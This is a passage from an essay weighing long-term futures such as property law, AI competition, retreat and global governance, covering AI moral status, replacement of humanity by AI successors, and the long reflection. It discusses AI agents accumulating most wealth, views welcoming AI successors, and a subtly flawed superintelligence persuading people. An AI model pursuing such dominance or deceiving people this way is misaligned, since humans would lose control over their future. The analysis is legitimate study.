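| Whose preferences count | Mostly those of owners, in proportion to wealth | Those of the agents that grow fastest | Those of the people who enforce the ban | Those of voters or rulers |
| Correcting mistakes | Possible through trade, courts and politics | Very hard, because nobody can act for the whole | Possible while people keep the necessary skills and industry | Easy if people can replace their rulers, otherwise very hard |
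| Use of space | Extensive, with many owners | As much as possible, as fast as possible | None | Anything from none to nearly all |

Retreat scores poorly on survival because small risks add up over long periods. If natural disasters had a one in a million chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of extinction within 100 million years would be 63 per cent. A society without advanced technology would have few ways to deflect an asteroid or leave the planet.

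A deep retreat might also be hard to reverse. Baum and colleagues judge that survivors of a catastrophe that destroyed industry would have roughly even odds of ever rebuilding it. The most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores are gone, though ruined cities would contain a lot of refined metal. People who gave up industry on purpose could preserve books and tools, so their chances should be better, but they would still face the same shortage of accessible fuel.

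Under shared property law, owners and voters can correct many small mistakes without anyone's permission, but early decisions about ownership may be harder to undo. William MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with an interim agreement and took nine years to replace it with a definitive one. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

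MacAskill would treat the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space in the same way. Property rights are harder to make temporary than a satellite agreement, because their holders can become powerful before the rights expire. If AI agents began with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, they would own about 46 per cent of the total when a 19-year law came up for renewal.

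Space raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a company or country that claimed most of it could outgrow all others without fighting them. MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse warn in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a first-come, first-served rule might leave a tiny group in control. Giving everyone alive an equal share might also go badly, since many people would have no use for theirs or would waste it.

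Goldstein and Salib reply that the first owners won't necessarily keep what they claim. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people with better uses for a resource, and high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, medium-sized claims, even on a first-come basis, to common ownership or billions of tiny shares. But the government was strong enough to break up Rockefeller's company, and a government might not be strong enough to break up a company with a billion times the Earth's energy supply.

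### If AI agents have moral status

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Moral status differs from legal personality, which companies have even though they cannot suffer. An AI agent might have both, or it might have only legal personality and own half the world's wealth without that wealth improving anyone's life.

The invented figures below show how much depends on this. They give each future's population in billions and each member's wellbeing, on a scale where zero is a life just worth living.

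| Future | Humans | AI agents | Total if AI agents are conscious | Total if they are not | Average if they are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared property law | 10 at 8 | 100 at 5 | 580 | 80 | 5.3 |
| Unsteered competition | 0 | 1,000 at 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Worldwide retreat | 5 at 6 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Global governance | 10 at 7 | 20 at 6 | 190 | 70 | 6.3 |

Judged by total wellbeing alone, competition ranks first if AI agents are conscious, because its population is so large, and last if they are not. If the probability that they are conscious is c, expected total wellbeing is 1,000c under competition and 80 + 500c under shared property law, so competition is better only if c is above 16 per cent.

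Global governance ranks first on average wellbeing and retreat ranks second. Some philosophers instead count only wellbeing above a "critical level" and subtract any shortfall. With that level at 2, shared property law scores 360 and competition scores minus 1,000, even though every AI agent under competition has a life worth living.

The astronomer Martin Rees expects humanity to be a stepping stone to artificial minds that design their own successors. His interview in The Trajectory's podcast series about such minds is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species. His condition that the machines be conscious is hard to meet, because nobody can yet tell which machines are.

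People could also treat AI systems badly without making them suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems treated as ordinary software might have much worse lives than they could have had. Owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it enjoys its work, and deleting it may be a kind of death. But if AI systems received full political rights and soon outvoted everyone else, they might neglect human values. Under shared property law, people would not own AI agents, but that does not settle when someone may switch one off or how many copies a poor agent may make.

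### If only preferences count

On another view, an agent's life goes well to the extent that the agent gets what it wants. An AI agent that felt nothing might still count morally, provided it had real preferences. This view makes competition look better, because an agent that wants only to work and copy itself would be easy to satisfy.

If satisfied preferences are all that make a life good, a designer could give an AI agent a good life by giving it very modest wishes and fulfilling them all. People could likewise alter their children to be content with mediocre lives. Anyone who finds such a world disappointing believes that something else also matters, such as pleasure, friendship or knowledge. Theories of what makes a life good mostly agree today, since friends and good health also make people happy. They would disagree about a mind designed to feel constant bliss but have no friends and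 know nothing.

Goldstein and Salib measure welfare by preferences in much of their argument for markets. They think a good future does not need inhabitants who are trying to do good, because a market can satisfy selfish people. They disagree with Joe Carlsmith, who thinks goodness ultimately has to come from agents who care about it. Goldstein and Salib concede that lock-in would be more worrying if pleasure, art or friendship mattered regardless of what anyone wanted.

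### If human continuity matters in itself

Many people would consider it a terrible loss if humanity were replaced, even by happier beings. On this view, competition is the worst of the four futures unless people survive in it, and retreat looks much better than its small population suggests.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain "just a tool for us". In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts this hope for a successor with "humanity forever" views, which hold that a great future must have recognisably human values. Both camps want to avoid an obvious disaster with AI. Moorhouse expects them to disagree deeply about what should come next, but thinks they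 might be able to trade and compromise.

Space makes a compromise easier, since people could keep the Earth while AI agents settled other stars. It is harder to define "continuity" over a million years. Baum and colleagues note that genetic change will probably turn our descendants into another species. A person who accepts this but rejects AI successors must explain which changes break continuity. One possible answer is that continuity requires biological descent, but that standard would include cruel descendants and exclude a kind AI shaped by human culture.

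### Must a successor be adaptive?

Robin Hanson starts by considering which futures can last. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive order will probably replace the present one. Even a successor with admirable values would soon give way to something else if it could not support itself. Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* adds that Hanson thinks replacement by AI may be a natural part of civilisation's evolution.

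In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes a debate in which Hanson's most confident prediction was that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances". When another participant worried that AIs might want only profit, Hanson answered that people already want profit. But people want profit largely for what it buys, such as a house or time with their children. An AI that wanted only profit would lack the things that make profit worth having.

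It is therefore reasonable to require a good successor to be adaptive, but adaptiveness alone does not make a successor good, since even a virus can be extremely adaptive. Nick Bostrom compared a rich civilisation with no conscious inhabitants to a Disneyland without children. If competition removed consciousness, as in one of his scenarios, the resulting civilisation might pass Hanson's test even though nobody was there to enjoy its wealth.

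Assadi is more cautious than either of them and leaves open how good or bad a future determined by competition would be. He uses the term "value erosion", coined by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, for the chance that competition permanently destroys much of the future's potential. Many good things in today's world came from evolution and competition, so what spreads and what is good may be related, but Assadi thinks it would be strange if the two matched perfectly. If the best possible future is many times better than a merely good one, an imperfect match could mean losing most of the available value.

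He also doubts that people could do much about it. Assadi measures tractability as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion if people make an effort)

Assadi expects that even a great effort would reduce the probability of value erosion only slightly, perhaps from 29 to 28 per cent, because value erosion is most likely in a world where deliberate decisions have little influence. The effort could also do harm. A world government might stop competition but turn into a tyranny, with no neighbouring states whose better way of life could embarrass it. If promoting a world government reduced the risk of value erosion by one percentage point but raised the risk of an equally bad tyranny by two, it would do more harm than good. Assadi thinks agreements between separate powers may be more promising.

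### Are the best futures a narrow target?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most futures fall far short of the best ones, with or without competition. They compare futures with the "best feasible future", which is better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. They give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A "mostly great" future has a value above 0.5, and a "eutopia" has a value above 0.9.

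As a test case, they imagine a hundred billion happy people who live in peace, do almost anything they like and cause hardly any suffering to animals or machines. This future could still be only a small fraction as good as the best feasible one. Its people might use one solar system out of billions, treat AI systems wrongly in some subtle way or misunderstand wellbeing. None of these mistakes would make them unhappy, so they might never notice.

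MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by treating value as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more. A single serious flaw is enough to ruin the result:

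1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

Much of this follows from multiplying the five factors. Averaging them would give the flawed future a score of 0.82. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, since nothing in a life can be enjoyed without it. It is less plausible for diversity, because a billion happy people with similar tastes do not seem to have lost 90 per cent of what makes their lives good.

The other part of the argument concerns scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value increases in proportion to the resources used well, a wonderful civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the uncomfortable implication that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the certainty of their hundred billion happy people.

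An upper limit on value avoids that gamble but does not necessarily make a great future easy to reach. Suppose good and bad things each have their own limit. A huge civilisation soon gets close to the limit on good, so more good adds almost nothing, but a tiny proportion of bad can still add up to a great deal. On one natural version of this view, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things is enough to keep a future from being mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find only a narrow class of moral views on which great futures are easy to reach, and they think those views have serious problems.

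A narrow target may still be reachable if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. But engineers could see when a machine failed to fly, while a civilisation that had missed most of its potential might not notice anything wrong.

Moorhouse also warns that "a tiny fraction of the best" need not mean "bad". The joy and freedom in such a future would be real and could far exceed everything humanity has achieved. One reader in the same discussion asked why people should aim for the narrow target at all if they will probably miss it. The reader would rather improve society's ability to move towards better conditions, even if society never reached the best ones.

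### Viatopia

MacAskill's own proposal partly meets that concern. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) recommends aiming for an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society that disagrees about its goals can still benefit from wealth, knowledge, trade and peace, just as a teenager with no career plans can benefit from a good education. The intermediate state should also keep many options open, let better arguments win over time and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

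By this standard, shared property law would support wealth and trade but may let early owners close off options. Worldwide retreat avoids some irreversible steps but gives up wealth and knowledge. Unsteered competition is the worst, because nobody could act on what society learned. A global government could provide everything on MacAskill's list or eliminate all of it.

Goldstein and Salib object to the formal definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They compare two plans. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. The plan has a 20 per cent chance of success, in which case it creates a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. The second plan keeps markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45 per cent of the maximum.

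| Plan | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize power | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Keep liberal institutions | 100% | 45% | 45% |

The liberal plan is four and a half times as good as the seizure of power, but only the seizure offers any chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which plan MacAskill's view recommends, or whether the answer would change if the liberal plan were worth only 15 per cent. They would choose the liberal plan in both cases.

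MacAskill had already written much of an answer. In *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Moorhouse say that the 50 per cent threshold is not special, and that going from 10 to 20 per cent is as valuable as going from 45 to 55. On that measure the liberal plan is clearly better. The newsletter version of his essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, also defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a benevolent dictatorship is tainted by how it began can deny that it leads to a near-best outcome.

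The example gives a good reason not to treat the threshold as a goal. It does not show that liberal institutions do better, because Goldstein and Salib chose the figures. If the five-factor model were right and liberal societies did no better than average, they would be worth 3 per cent, and seizing power would be the better choice. To match a liberal plan worth 45 per cent, the seizure would need a 90 per cent chance of success, and few coups by people sure of their own good morals have had results that would justify such confidence.

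The two sides agree more than this dispute suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise an "easygoing liberalism" that would be content with a modest number of rich, free people. Goldstein and Salib answer that their liberalism strongly favours a future with far more people, who are also far richer.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Its supporters have suggested lengths from centuries to a million years. Hanson responded with a post called *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021).

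Goldstein and Salib see a conflict between long preparation and economic growth. At 3 per cent growth a year, output would increase roughly 360-fold in 200 years, which would transform society. People could spend two centuries preparing for such changes only if they delayed those changes in the meantime. To keep output from doubling in that time, they would have to hold growth below 0.35 per cent a year. Over 10,000 years, growth of only 0.1 per cent a year would multiply output about 22,000 times.

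This is a strong objection to a reflection that freezes society. But growth, though it changes a great deal, doesn't rule out every later choice, so supporters could propose letting the economy grow and postponing only a few steps, such as claiming other stars or giving permanent power to an AI system. MacAskill suggests, for example, that limits on claiming resources in space could begin once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's.

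If everyone waited, postponing settlement would only slightly reduce the volume that settlers could reach. If they would otherwise spread at a constant speed for 10 billion years, a delay of 200 years would reduce that volume by about 0.000006 per cent, and a delay of a million years by 0.03 per cent, ignoring the expansion of the universe. However, a group that left early could take the best places while everyone else was still reflecting. Somebody would have to stop it, so even this limited reflection would require some of the powers of a global government.

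Goldstein and Salib consider two other versions of the reflection. In the first, it may already be under way, because liberal societies have argued about how to live for centuries. In that case, they do not see what new process its supporters want. In the second, people could hand the task to a superintelligence that did millions of years of thinking in an hour. MacAskill also notes that superintelligence could shorten the reflection in calendar time, and he no longer assumes that it must be long.

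The quick version would avoid the problem of growth, but its conclusions might shock people. Goldstein and Salib would consider it illiberal to make society obey those conclusions, and they suspect that the AI would persuade few people if it could only argue for them in public. An article from Forethought on handing ethical reflection to AI argues that this dilemma is less serious than it looks. If some things are objectively valuable, people should prefer them to what they happen to want. If nothing is objectively valuable, a reflective AI would only develop human values further, so its conclusions should not be so alien.

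That may be a good reason to follow an AI that has reasoned correctly, but it does not help people recognise one. A superintelligence with a subtle flaw could present its conclusions just as persuasively. People who could not follow millions of years of reasoning would have to judge the AI by other means, such as whether several independently built systems agreed. They could also try its advice in one place first and keep the power to stop.
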